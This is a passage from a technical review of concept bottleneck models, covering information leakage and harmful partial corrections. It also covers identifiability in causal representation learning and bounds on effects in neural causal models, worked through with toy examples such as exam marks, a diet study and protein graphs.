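| Other wings | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Rounded to 0 or 1, the unit's output is always right about the wings. But the species can be determined from the exact output, even though the wings carry no information about it.

Mutual information, written *I*(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses it to define two forms of leakage. Write $C_i$ for the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ for the network's representation of it, and *Y* for the task label, here the species. Leakage between concepts means that the representation of one concept carries more information about another than the true value does:

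$$
I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)
$$

Leakage of the task label means the same for *Y*:

$$
I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)
$$

In the bird example, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is one bit, which is enough to distinguish two equally likely species.

Comparing totals in this way can miss leakage, because a noisy unit might lose some information about its concept and gain as much from elsewhere. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure $I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C)$, the information that the representations add about the label once all the true concepts are known. They estimate it by comparing how well two classifiers predict the label, one trained on the true concepts alone and the other on the true concepts plus the representations. On artificial data, the estimates mostly fell as the researchers reduced the leakage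 they had built in. But some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

How much a bottleneck leaks depends partly on how its concept encoder and label predictor learn. In joint training, the two learn together, and errors in predicting the label also adjust the concept units, so label information can build up in them. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, from the concept labels alone, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's decimal outputs. The task label no longer shapes the concept units, but the predictor can still use any extra information in those decimals. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true zeros and ones, so it does not learn to rely on the decimals. Hard bottlenecks pass only zeros and ones to the predictor, even after training. Makonnen and colleagues note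 that hard bottlenecks still leak, though less. A unit's errors can follow a pattern that reveals something about the label.

### Scrambling the concepts

A simple test for leakage is to give each training image the concept labels of another image and retrain the network. The labels keep their overall statistics but no longer describe the images. If a design's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. Park (2026) ran this test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, using 892 concepts and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, where guessing is right 1% of the time.

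| Design | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Latent-class bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Hard bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.3% |

The latent-class bottleneck is Park's own design. It passes zeros and ones to the predictor and also learns which concepts tend to occur together, so that correcting one updates the others. The stochastic bottleneck models these dependencies differently. The label-free bottleneck learns its concepts without human labels, by imitating CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It passes continuous values to the predictor.

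The label-free design scored 64.8% with the right concepts for each image, so scrambling them did not reduce its accuracy. Hundreds of continuous numbers computed from an image preserve a lot of information about it, whatever their names are. Correcting the concepts gave similar evidence. When Park replaced 50 randomly chosen concepts with their true values, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.0% in the hard bottleneck but fell from 64.8% to 61.2% in the label-free one.

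The test retrains the network, so it measures what information a design *can* carry past its concepts. The network trained on the correct labels may have relied more on its concepts. A design that stays at 1% has passed a demanding test, but its individual units could still pick up information about one another.

### The case for benign leakage

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing it is impractical when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is, because the network then needs some way to use the rest of the image to be accurate. For example, a list that leaves out scales isn't enough to identify a reptile reliably.

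A hybrid bottleneck adds unnamed units beside the named ones. Espinosa Zarlenga trained one on photographs of 200 bird species, with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units, and compared it with an independently trained strict bottleneck, which had only the 22 concepts. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, and the strict bottleneck identified 47.6%. The named units in both networks detected their concepts about equally well.

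Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Write *X* for the image and *R* for the part of the representation that holds the extra information. Sufficiency requires *R* to contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts:

$$
I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)
$$

Localisation requires the information about each named concept to sit in the component that a user changes when correcting that concept. For a hybrid bottleneck this means

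$$
I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid R, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})
$$

where $-i$ stands for all the other concepts. If the unnamed units also contained the wing colour, for instance, the "black wings" unit would add little to them, and correcting it might change nothing.

To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises errors in the predictions the network makes when every concept is set to its true value. Under some assumptions, minimising this penalty is provably equivalent to achieving sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected unit is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere.

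The experiments offer some support. Corrections hardly helped the large hybrid when it was trained without the penalty, but improved its accuracy considerably when it was trained with it. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which units mattered most for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted units in the hybrid trained with the penalty were also in the strict bottleneck's top five, although the hybrid had 522 units. Two strict bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the strict one. In another experiment, the researcher trained an ordinary network to predict species, but not to detect the concepts, while setting some of its neurons to the true concept values. Those neurons came to track the concepts fairly well by themselves. The way a network uses a unit can therefore help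 give the unit its meaning.

### When corrections make things worse

An expert who uses a concept bottleneck rarely checks every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues study what happens when the expert corrects only some of them. They call a correction harmful if it increases the expected error of the final prediction.

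Correcting the value of a named unit can make a network's answer worse, because the rest of the network has adapted to the wrong value. Suppose the answer is the sum of a named unit and an unnamed one, and the right answer is 1. The named unit outputs 0.8 when its true value is 1, and the unnamed unit has learned to supply the missing 0.2. If an expert corrects the named unit to 1, the answer rises from 1 to 1.2.

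Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can increase the error even when a network comes close to meeting both conditions. In the cases they construct, localisation holds exactly and the shortfall in sufficiency can be made arbitrarily small, yet the increase in error can still be made arbitrarily large. The theorem does not cover networks that meet both conditions exactly, because these cases always have some shortfall in sufficiency, but trained networks are unlikely to meet both exactly.

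They then tested hybrid bottlenecks on the bird photographs, with 80 lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. The table shows the change in final error relative to the uncorrected network, averaged over the lists.

| Training | Change in error after correcting everything | Largest increase along the way | Orders with a harmful stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
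| With a further penalty on harmful steps | not compared here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

The further penalty applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. These increases were very common on this dataset but small, and the further penalty made them much smaller without eliminating them. They were more common when the list of concepts left out more of the relevant information. Neither penalty had much effect on accuracy, which stayed at about 78%. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty did make the named units slightly less accurate at detecting their own concepts, and the further penalty recovered only part of that loss.

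### Where the two sides differ

Measurement can settle part of this dispute. Critics say that leakage makes corrections unreliable. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments show that it doesn't have to, at least when an expert corrects everything, and the later paper shows that partial corrections need separate training and testing. Whether setting "black wings" to 0 also answers a what-if question about birds depends on the causal graph.

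How much accuracy a network gains from information beyond the named concepts depends on the list of concepts. Park used 112 concepts for the same bird photographs. A hard bottleneck scored 67.3% and a jointly trained one with continuous values scored 67.5%, so allowing leakage through those values added almost no accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment, which found the 26-point gap, used 22 concepts and a hybrid with 500 extra units.

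The deeper disagreement is about the purpose of a named unit. Almudévar and colleagues want a unit to represent only its own concept, so that a user who reads the concepts knows what the prediction was based on. Espinosa Zarlenga wants a network that predicts accurately and responds properly to an expert's corrections, and replies that an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain a strict bottleneck's predictions either.

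That reply confuses two kinds of explanation. Twenty-two concepts cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species, but in a hard bottleneck they completely explain the network's output, because the predictor receives nothing else. A bank that has to show which facts influenced a loan decision needs this property and may have to accept lower accuracy to get it. The bank would still have to check the units' errors for patterns. The hybrid is better for a birdwatcher who wants a good identification and can point out that the wings are black.

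## When do the data determine the hidden variables?

A concept bottleneck needs someone to label the concepts, and often nobody can. A camera records pixels and a sequencing machine records gene activity, but the causes of interest, such as the positions of objects or the state of a cell, are hidden. Causal representation learning tries to recover these hidden variables, and the causal relations between them, from the recordings. It usually uses a network with an encoder, which estimates the hidden variables from the recordings, and a decoder, which reconstructs the recordings from those estimates. The network can reproduce every recording perfectly even when its estimates of the hidden variables are wrong.

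### Three explanations of the same marks

Suppose that pupils' exam marks depend on two hidden abilities, numerical ability *n* and verbal ability *v*. The abilities are independent, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Measured from the average, a pupil's physics mark is 2*n* + *v* and the history mark is *n* + 2*v*. Someone who sees only the marks could describe the same pupils with two other variables:

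$$
g = \frac{n+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad l = \frac{v-n}{\sqrt{2}}
$$

We can call *g* general ability and *l* a leaning towards words. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For Gaussian variables combined in this way, zero covariance means independence, so *g* and *l* have the same joint distribution as *n* and *v*. We have rotated the axes by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work as well.

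| Hidden variables | Physics | History |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical and verbal ability (true) | 2*n* + *v* | *n* + 2*v* |
| General ability and leaning | 2.12*g* − 0.71*l* | 2.12*g* + 0.71*l* |
| Two units of a masked decoder | 2.24*a* | 1.79*a* + 1.34*b* |

All three rows give each mark a variance of 5 and the pair a covariance of 4. Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so we cannot tell the rows apart, however many marks we collect. But the rows imply different effects of interventions. A course that raised numerical ability by 1 would add 2 points in physics and 1 in history, whereas raising general ability by 1 would add 2.12 points in both.

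The third row comes from a decoder whose mask removes the connection from the second hidden unit to the physics mark. Under that mask, the variances and covariance determine the connection strengths, apart from their signs. The masked model is therefore identifiable and fits the marks perfectly, but its unique solution is wrong because the first unit blends both abilities.

### Why independence is not enough

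Statisticians have known about this rotation problem for decades from factor analysis, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. For linear mixtures like the exam marks, the problem disappears if the hidden variables are not Gaussian. Suppose a separate coin toss sets each ability to +1 or −1. Then *l* must be 0 whenever *g* is not, so *g* and *l* are no longer independent, and an analyst looking for independent variables can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this principle to recover independent, non-Gaussian variables up to their order, sign and scale.

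If the mixture can be nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the hidden variables. Given any two recordings, we can replace the second with its percentile among cases that share the same value of the first. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the value of the first recording, so the two are independent. The first recording could then be mistaken for a hidden variable, even though it is a mixture. The same method works after any initial transformation of the recordings, so almost any mixture could be mistaken for a hidden variable.

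Georges Darmois published this construction in 1952. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it in 1999, and Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a variant in 2019, when many researchers hoped that deep networks would separate hidden factors without supervision. Assuming that the variables are non-Gaussian doesn't help. As *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out, a nonlinear function can make each variable Gaussian, after which they can be rotated again. Causally related variables are even harder to recover, because they aren't independent.

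### Comparing groups

Researchers have therefore looked for extra information that rules out the false explanations. One kind is an observed auxiliary variable, such as the school each pupil attends. Suppose numerical ability has variance 4 at one school, while verbal ability still has variance 1. The covariance of *g* and *l* at that school is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. If we assume the hidden variables are independent within each school, we can rule out *g* and *l*.

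The comparison also works for nonlinear mixtures. Let $p_0(x)$ be the density of a set of marks *x* at an ordinary school, where both variances are 1, and $p_1(x)$ the density at the school with more varied numerical ability. Then

$$
\log p_1(x) - \log p_0(x) = \tfrac{3}{8}n^2 - \log 2
$$

The nonlinear function from abilities to marks stretches and squeezes the space in the same way at both schools, so its effect cancels when we compare them. The remaining difference depends only on *n*. Adding a third school with more varied verbal ability gives a difference that depends only on *v*. A rival model could still account for these differences with linear mixtures of *n*² and *v*². Hyvärinen and colleagues rule out these mixtures with linear ICA, which requires the abilities to be independent in the pooled data too. A later proof drops that condition.

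The method needs more groups than hidden variables, and the groups must differ enough. It recovers the variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. In the exam example the transformation is squaring, so the data show how far a pupil is from average but not whether the pupil is above or below it.

The cancellation also requires that the abilities produce marks in the same way at every school. If one school marks history differently, the standard proof fails. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) covers such cases by assuming that the mixing function never stretches or shrinks volumes, a condition the paper calls quite strict.

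### Change over time

Time periods can serve as the groups instead of schools if the variances change from one period to the next. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) extends this to data in which nobody has recorded when the periods begin and end. The model infers them by assuming that the system switches between a few hidden states.

Steady persistence over time can also help identify the hidden variables. Suppose every pupil sits both exams each week, and the two abilities are independent of each other at any delay. Numerical ability has a correlation of 0.9 with its value a week earlier, while verbal ability has a correlation of only 0.1. This week's *g* then has a covariance of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4 with last week's *l*, so *g* and *l* are not independent across weeks and can be ruled out. If both abilities persisted equally, the covariance would be zero and the rotation would be possible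 again. A theorem from 2017 covers equal persistence, provided the series are sufficiently non-Gaussian and depend strongly enough on their own past. The data then determine the variables except for their order and a monotonic transformation of each, which preserves or reverses the ranking of its values.

### Interventions on the hidden variables

Suppose some schools introduce a numeracy course and others a reading course. The first raises average marks in the ratio 2 to 1 and the second in the ratio 1 to 2. If the hidden variables were *g* and *l*, each course would have to change both. If we assume that each course targets a single hidden variable, we can therefore reject *g* and *l*, and only the order and scale of the abilities remain undetermined. Identifying the abilities is harder if numerical ability also affects verbal ability, because the numeracy course then changes both abilities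 and the method must also infer the causal graph.

A 2023 theorem by Jiaqi Zhang and colleagues covers this harder case for soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without fixing its value. Zhang, Li and Zheleva (2025) restate its conditions in *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data*. At least one intervention must target each hidden variable, and no intervention may target more than one. The recordings must be a polynomial function of the hidden variables that meets a rank condition. Each intervention's effect on its target, and on certain variables the target directly affects, must also be impossible to hide by adding a linear combination of variables that are not downstream of the target. The data then determine the graph and the targets up to an equivalence class of models that generate the same distributions with and without the interventions.

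The single-target condition is hard to meet with text. Joshi and colleagues consider pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, a method can recover a blend of the two, but not either one separately.

### Sparse connections and additive decoders

A designer can also restrict how the hidden variables depend on one another. In the weekly exams, each ability depends only on its own value a week earlier, which makes two arrows. The same process in the other variables is

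$$
g_t = 0.5\,g_{t-1} - 0.4\,l_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad l_t = -0.4\,g_{t-1} + 0.5\,l_{t-1} + \text{noise}
$$

which makes four. Mechanism sparsity, a method that favours models with few arrows between hidden variables, would choose the abilities. It assumes that the true graph is sparse and that mixing the variables would add arrows. If both abilities persisted equally, *g* and *l* would also need only two arrows, and the method could not separate them. Apart from order and scale, then, it leaves open any mixture that the pattern of arrows doesn't exclude.

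*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* instead assumes that the connections from the hidden variables to the recordings are sparse, which can make the hidden variables identifiable even in the linear Gaussian case. In the exam marks example, choosing the model with fewer connections would select the masked decoder, which has three, over the true model, which has four. The paper's theorem doesn't apply to this example because the true connections aren't sparse.

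Additive decoders divide the hidden variables into blocks, compute a separate output from each block and add the outputs. This suits pictures of several objects that don't overlap. If a pixel depends on *n*², rewriting it in terms of *g* and *l* produces the product *gl*, which can't be written as a function of *g* plus a function of *l*. Linear functions produce no such product, so the method works only if the functions that compute the block outputs are nonlinear enough. According to Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, the guarantee covers whole blocks, but it doesn't determine their order or rule out an invertible transformation within each block. For example, a block for a ball might contain its height and horizontal position, mixed in an unknown way.

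How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the causal question. Suppose a network recovers patients' blood pressure only up to an unknown invertible transformation. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that this is not enough to estimate a drug's average effect on blood pressure, because the units are unknown. The transformed values can still be enough to adjust for blood pressure when it is a confounder, since patients with equal transformed values also have equal blood pressure.

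### A design that can lose its guarantee and keep predicting

Zhang, Li and Zheleva's GraCE-VAE model predicts how cells respond to deliberate alterations to their genes. Its encoder takes as input the activity of thousands of genes and a network of known protein interactions and biological pathways (sets of genes that work together). Its decoder contains a structural causal model of the hidden variables, and a separate part learns which hidden variable each alteration targets.

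The biological network enters only the encoder, so the decoder is the same kind of model as in the 2023 theorem. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to GraCE-VAE, with the further assumption that pathway information adds nothing about gene activity once the hidden variables are known. The guarantee no longer applies if pathways affect genes in some way that the hidden variables miss, and it doesn't cover the graph as a whole if some hidden variable is not targeted by any alteration. The model can still train and predict in both cases.

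The researchers trained versions of the model on cells with one altered gene and tested them on cells with one or two. The table shows *R*², the share of variation that each version explained, for the genes that responded most.

| Version | One gene altered | Two genes altered |
|---|---|---|
| GraCE-VAE | 0.945 | 0.785 |
| Half the network's links replaced at random | 0.927 | 0.779 |
| No biological network | 0.902 | 0.738 |
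| No causal decoder | 0.949 | 0.717 |

The causal decoder clearly helped with unseen combinations. Using the correct biological links hardly helped. The first two rows differ by 0.006, much less than the variation of about 0.02 between training runs. None of these scores shows whether the hidden variables are the right ones. Nobody knows the true hidden graph of a cell, so Zhang and colleagues treat the learned graph as a source of hypotheses.

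### When blocks keep their causal meaning

If the data determine only whole blocks, two networks trained on the same data can use different coordinates inside each block. Zaghw and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether an intervention on a concept still means the same thing when the coordinates differ in this way. They describe a network's hidden coordinates as a detailed causal model and the concepts as a simpler one. In a causal abstraction, the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed one. In the kind of abstraction they study, each concept depends on one block, and setting the whole block to a fixed value sets its concept.

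The theorem identifies the changes of coordinates that preserve every such abstraction. Such a change may apply any invertible function to each block separately, and may then move coordinates to new positions, provided that the record of which coordinates belong to which concept is updated to match. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction built on the blocks.

The smallest example has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1 and each a block by itself, with one concept per coordinate. Consider new coordinates $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where ⊕ is exclusive or (1 if exactly one of the two is 1). No information is lost, since $x_1 = y_1 \oplus y_2$. Now set the first concept to 0:

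| Old coordinates before | Old coordinates after do($x_1$ = 0) | New coordinates before | New coordinates after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the old coordinates, the intervention always sets $x_1$ to the same value. In the new ones, it must set $y_1$ to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it copies $y_2$ into $y_1$ instead of setting $y_1$ to a constant. The concepts also no longer have separate blocks, because the first now depends on both coordinates and the second depends on $y_2$. A change of coordinates that only flipped $x_1$ would have been harmless, because do($x_1$ = 0) would become do($y_1$ = 1).

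A change that mixes blocks can still leave a particular abstraction unchanged. Suppose the blocks are $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$, with concepts $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_3 \oplus x_4$. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_2 \oplus x_3$ mixes the blocks, but both concepts keep their values, because $x_3$ cancels out of the first and the second uses neither of the replaced variables.

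The theorem implies that only edits to whole blocks of a network's hidden states have a dependable meaning. A single coordinate within a block might control height in one network and a blend of height and width in another. The theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, so finding them is a separate problem. It also assumes deterministic models and an exact match between the two levels.

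Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the result with 11 small additive networks trained on artificial data. They used labelled examples to match one network's blocks to concepts, edited a block in that network, and translated the edit for the others. They excluded six of the other ten networks because these reconstructed the data too poorly, which shows that training often failed to find a good solution even with a decoder that matches how the data arise. In the remaining four, the edited outputs had errors of at most 1.2% on a normalised scale.

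### A test with known causes

Identifiability theorems usually assume unlimited data and perfect training. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests how methods built on these theorems perform in practice. It uses a light tunnel, a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The hidden variables are the tunnel's five inputs, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers chose these inputs, so they knew their values exactly. They also wrote the causal model that generated the inputs, so the test covers only the step from hidden variables to recordings.

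A network trained with the true values of all five inputs can recover them from the photographs, so the photographs contain the information needed. The researchers tested three methods that aren't given these values, on real recordings and on recordings from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

Contrastive causal representation learning uses data from interventions on each hidden variable, in this case 60,000 images. The average correlation between each true variable and the learned variable matched to it was 0.89 on simulated images and 0.29 on real ones. On the real images, the learned graph averaged 7.6 errors, compared with 2 on the simulated ones, and varied greatly across five runs. The method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image, but noise in a real camera breaks that assumption.

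The second method, multiview learning, looks for causes that two kinds of recording share. It recovered the light's colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors because the camera's encoder did not pick up the angles, even though each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly. The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences in which the intervened variable is known at every step. On average, its learned variables explained only 9% of the variation in the inputs they should have matched, and only 12% in the simulation.

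The last two methods did poorly even in the simulation, which suggests that real-world noise is not their main problem. Gamella and colleagues checked their code with the original experiments and searched widely for good settings, but they could not rule out unsuitable architectures or too little data as the cause. Their results are therefore evidence against the methods as used in practice, but do not refute the theorems.

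The revised version, which followed discussions with Locatello and colleagues, corrects a statement about how the multiview method was scored and clarifies that different inputs do produce different images. The published abstract had reported that all three methods fail to recover the causes, while the revised version says that they fail to consistently recover them.

Yao and colleagues, including Locatello and the lead developer of the multiview method, have since criticised the usual scores. If one hidden variable strongly affects another, a unit that contains only the first will also predict the second, so a high *R*² for a variable does not show that the unit represents it. In one of their simulations, a unit that correctly isolated one variable still had *R*² values of 0.75 and 0.80 for two others. They propose testing instead whether a unit carries information about a variable once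 all the other variables are known. This criticism casts some doubt on the multiview method's one success, but not on the failures, because a unit that cannot even predict a variable has not recovered it. The problem doesn't arise for CITRIS, because Gamella and colleagues computed its scores on independent inputs.

A larger test on simulated scenes also found weak results. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) applied four methods to images of simple physical processes, such as a ball on a slope, without ensuring that the methods' assumptions held. A network trained with the correct answers reached an average correlation of 0.99 with the true variables. The best of the four methods reached 0.58, and mechanism sparsity reached 0.26. The best method compares groups, here camera views, and needs more than the four available. Its score rose clearly when the researchers generated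 a version of one scene with enough views.

Three of the four methods nevertheless had *R*² values between 0.84 and 0.97 for the hidden variables taken together. They captured most of the information about the scene but did not separate it into the right variables, so someone who wanted to change only the ball's mass would not know which coordinates to edit.

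## If the causal graph is given, which what-if questions can the network answer?

Suppose an expert has drawn the causal graph, and the records contain every variable we want to ask about, correctly labelled, although some common causes may be missing. A network can learn to reproduce the statistics of these records. What-if questions are harder because they concern cases that the records do not contain.

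### One network per variable

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose mechanisms are neural networks. Each variable has its own network, whose only inputs are random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the variable's direct causes in the graph. If the graph allows two variables to have a hidden common cause, their networks share a noise input. The model generates a sample by drawing the noise and running the networks in causal order. An intervention on a variable replaces its network with a constant and leaves the other networks unchanged.

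The hospital example would need three networks. The drug network receives hypertension and its own noise input. The survival network receives the drug variable and a noise input that it shares with the hypertension network. This shared noise represents natural resistance, which affects both hypertension and survival but which nobody recorded.

Xia and colleagues prove that every acyclic structural causal model whose recorded variables each have finitely many values has a neural causal model that matches it at all three levels of the causal hierarchy.

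The theorem guarantees that the right weights exist, but not that training will find them. Training only measures how well a model fits the records, and two models can fit them equally well while predicting different results for the same intervention.

Suppose X and Y are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1 in a model where Y copies X, but 0.5 in a model where a hidden coin toss sets both.

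Neither more records nor a larger network would help us choose between these models, because both already fit the data perfectly. The answer comes from the graph the designer draws. It is 1 if the graph has an arrow from X to Y and no common cause, and 0.5 if it has only a common cause.

This is the normal situation. Write $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ for everything a model implies at the levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. For a true model $M^*$, level *j* is said to collapse to a lower level *i* if every neural causal model $\hat{M}$ satisfies

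$$
L_i(\hat{M}) = L_i(M^*) \;\Rightarrow\; L_j(\hat{M}) = L_j(M^*)
$$

For some true models, any network that matches the truth at the lower level would also match it at the higher one. The neural causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of such models has measure zero. They exist, but picking one at random has zero probability, like hitting a line of no width with a dart. Using neural networks as the mechanisms therefore does not avoid the limit that Bareinboim and colleagues proved.

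### Searching for the largest and smallest answer

A graph can narrow the possibilities without reducing them to one. Xia and colleagues use an invented study of diet and blood pressure with these results, in people out of 256:

| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Few vegetables | 34 | 78 |
| Many vegetables | 90 | 54 |

A doctor believes that diet affects blood pressure and that some unrecorded factor, such as ethnicity, may affect both. She wants to know what share of people would have high blood pressure if everyone ate many vegetables. Of the 256 people in her records, 144 already do, and the 54 of them who have high blood pressure would still have it. The records don't show how the other 112 would respond, so the share could be anywhere from 0.21 (54/256), if none of them had high blood pressure, to 0.65 (166/256), if all of them did.

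Xia and colleagues construct four neural causal models that reproduce the table exactly:

| Model | Share with high blood pressure if everyone ate many vegetables |
|---|---|
| Diet affects blood pressure, no hidden common cause | 0.375 |
| Blood pressure affects diet, not the reverse | 0.516 |
| Hidden common cause, largest possible answer | 0.648 |
| Hidden common cause, smallest possible answer | 0.211 |

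The true answer is 0.469, which we know only because the study is invented. The doctor's graph excludes the model in which blood pressure affects diet but is compatible with all the others. Someone who trained a single network and trusted its answer might conclude that vegetables lower blood pressure or raise it, depending on which model training happened to find.

The test for identifiability makes use of this disagreement. It trains two copies of the graph-constrained model on the same *n* records. One copy minimises

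$$
-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(v_k) \;-\; \lambda \log P(y \mid do(x))
$$

where $v_k$ is the *k*-th record. The first term is small when the model fits the records, and the second is small when the model's answer to the what-if question is large. The other copy has $1 - P(y \mid do(x))$ in the second term, which pushes its answer down. The weight *λ* shrinks during training, so that by the end the fit matters most. If both copies arrive at the same answer, the effect is identifiable and that answer is the effect. If they don't, the graph and the records leave the question open. Xia and colleagues prove that this test is always correct, given perfect training, unlimited data and records in which every combination of values occurs.

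In the diet study, the two copies would end near 0.21 and 0.65. One more measurement closes the gap. Suppose the researchers also record sodium intake, and the graph states that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium and that the unrecorded factor does not affect sodium directly. The effect of diet on sodium then comes straight from the records: 25% of people who eat many vegetables have a high sodium intake. To find the effect of sodium on blood pressure, we compare people who have the same diet, and then average over the two diets. This gives a 37.5% rate of high blood pressure if everyone had a low sodium intake and 75% if everyone had a high one. Combining the two steps, we get

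$$
0.75 \times 0.375 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.469
$$

which is the true value. Every neural causal model that has this graph and fits the records gives the same answer, including one that Xia and colleagues construct with mechanisms quite unlike the true ones. The answer does require the graph to be right. If vegetables also affected blood pressure in some other way, the calculation would fail.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

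The test works only because neural causal models are so flexible that if they all give the same answer, all structural causal models with that graph do too. With a more restricted design, the largest and smallest answers can match just because the design excludes the true model.

Many causal architectures assume there are no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, a known graph makes the effect of every intervention identifiable, so these networks always return a definite number. Every such model that fits the original diet records would give 0.375, and the search would wrongly classify the effect as identifiable.

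Xia and colleagues also describe a simpler design that allows hidden common causes but restricts the formula so that changing a cause always flips its effect. Every such model that fits the diet records would give (34 + 54)/256, or 0.344. Each design gives a single, precise answer that is wrong. Adding a functional bias to make training easier can therefore create false certainty, even when the graph is correct.

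### How well the search works

Xia and colleagues tested the search on eight small graphs, four with an identifiable effect and four without, using 10,000 simulated cases in each trial. The gap between the two copies slowly shrank towards zero when the effect was identifiable, but grew quickly and stayed large when it was not. Real training never closes the gap completely, so users have to choose a cut-off. Stopping too early can make an identifiable effect look unidentifiable.

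The researchers also trained an ordinary generative model on data from the four identifiable graphs, without giving it the graphs, and treated its associations as effects. More data improved its fit to the records, but it estimated the effect correctly for only one graph, where the association equals the effect of intervening.

Pearl's do-calculus, a set of algebraic rules for causal graphs, can also decide identifiability, and it requires no training. Xia and colleagues suggest applying such rules first, then using the network to estimate the effects they show to be identifiable. Their main tests used only yes-or-no variables. For images, Xia's *Causal Generative Modeling* groups low-level data such as pixels into high-level concepts and models the causes and effects among those concepts.

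### When only a class of graphs is known

Often nobody knows the whole graph. Observational data alone usually narrow it down only to a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independencies among the variables. *Neural Causal Models Under Markov Equivalence* (Ejaz, Pan and colleagues) gives an example with three proteins. A drug developer wants to change the activity of protein A, which is hard to target safely, by acting on protein X. A third protein, Y, is related to A only through X. Three graphs fit this pattern: Y → X → A, Y ← X → A and Y ← X ← A.

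Suppose that A is high in 50% of all samples and in 80% of samples where X is high. If there are no hidden common causes, forcing X to be high makes A high in 80% of cases under either graph with an arrow from X to A. Under Y ← X ← A, forcing X does not affect A, which stays high in 50% of cases. The bounds are therefore 0.5 and 0.8. In this example, the true probability must be one of those two values, and an experiment on X would show which.

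With many variables, there can be too many graphs to check one by one. Ejaz and colleagues instead let each variable's network receive every other variable multiplied by a mask entry between 0 and 1, and train the mask together with the weights. Constraints keep the mask within the equivalence class. One of them excludes cycles by requiring that

$$
\operatorname{tr}(e^{m}) - n = 0
$$

where *m* is the matrix of mask entries and *n* the number of variables. The matrix exponential $e^m$ adds up routes of every length through the graph, and its trace, tr, counts those that return to where they started. For the three proteins, arrows in both directions between X and A would make the left-hand side about 1.09, which violates the constraint. Another constraint forbids arrows into X from both Y and A, because that graph would imply that Y and A are unrelated until one takes X into account.

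Ejaz and colleagues prove that, given the true distribution of the recorded variables, the largest and smallest answers under these constraints are the exact bounds for the class. The attention version of their model adds the logarithm of each mask entry to the scores before the softmax, so blocked variables get a weight of exactly zero.

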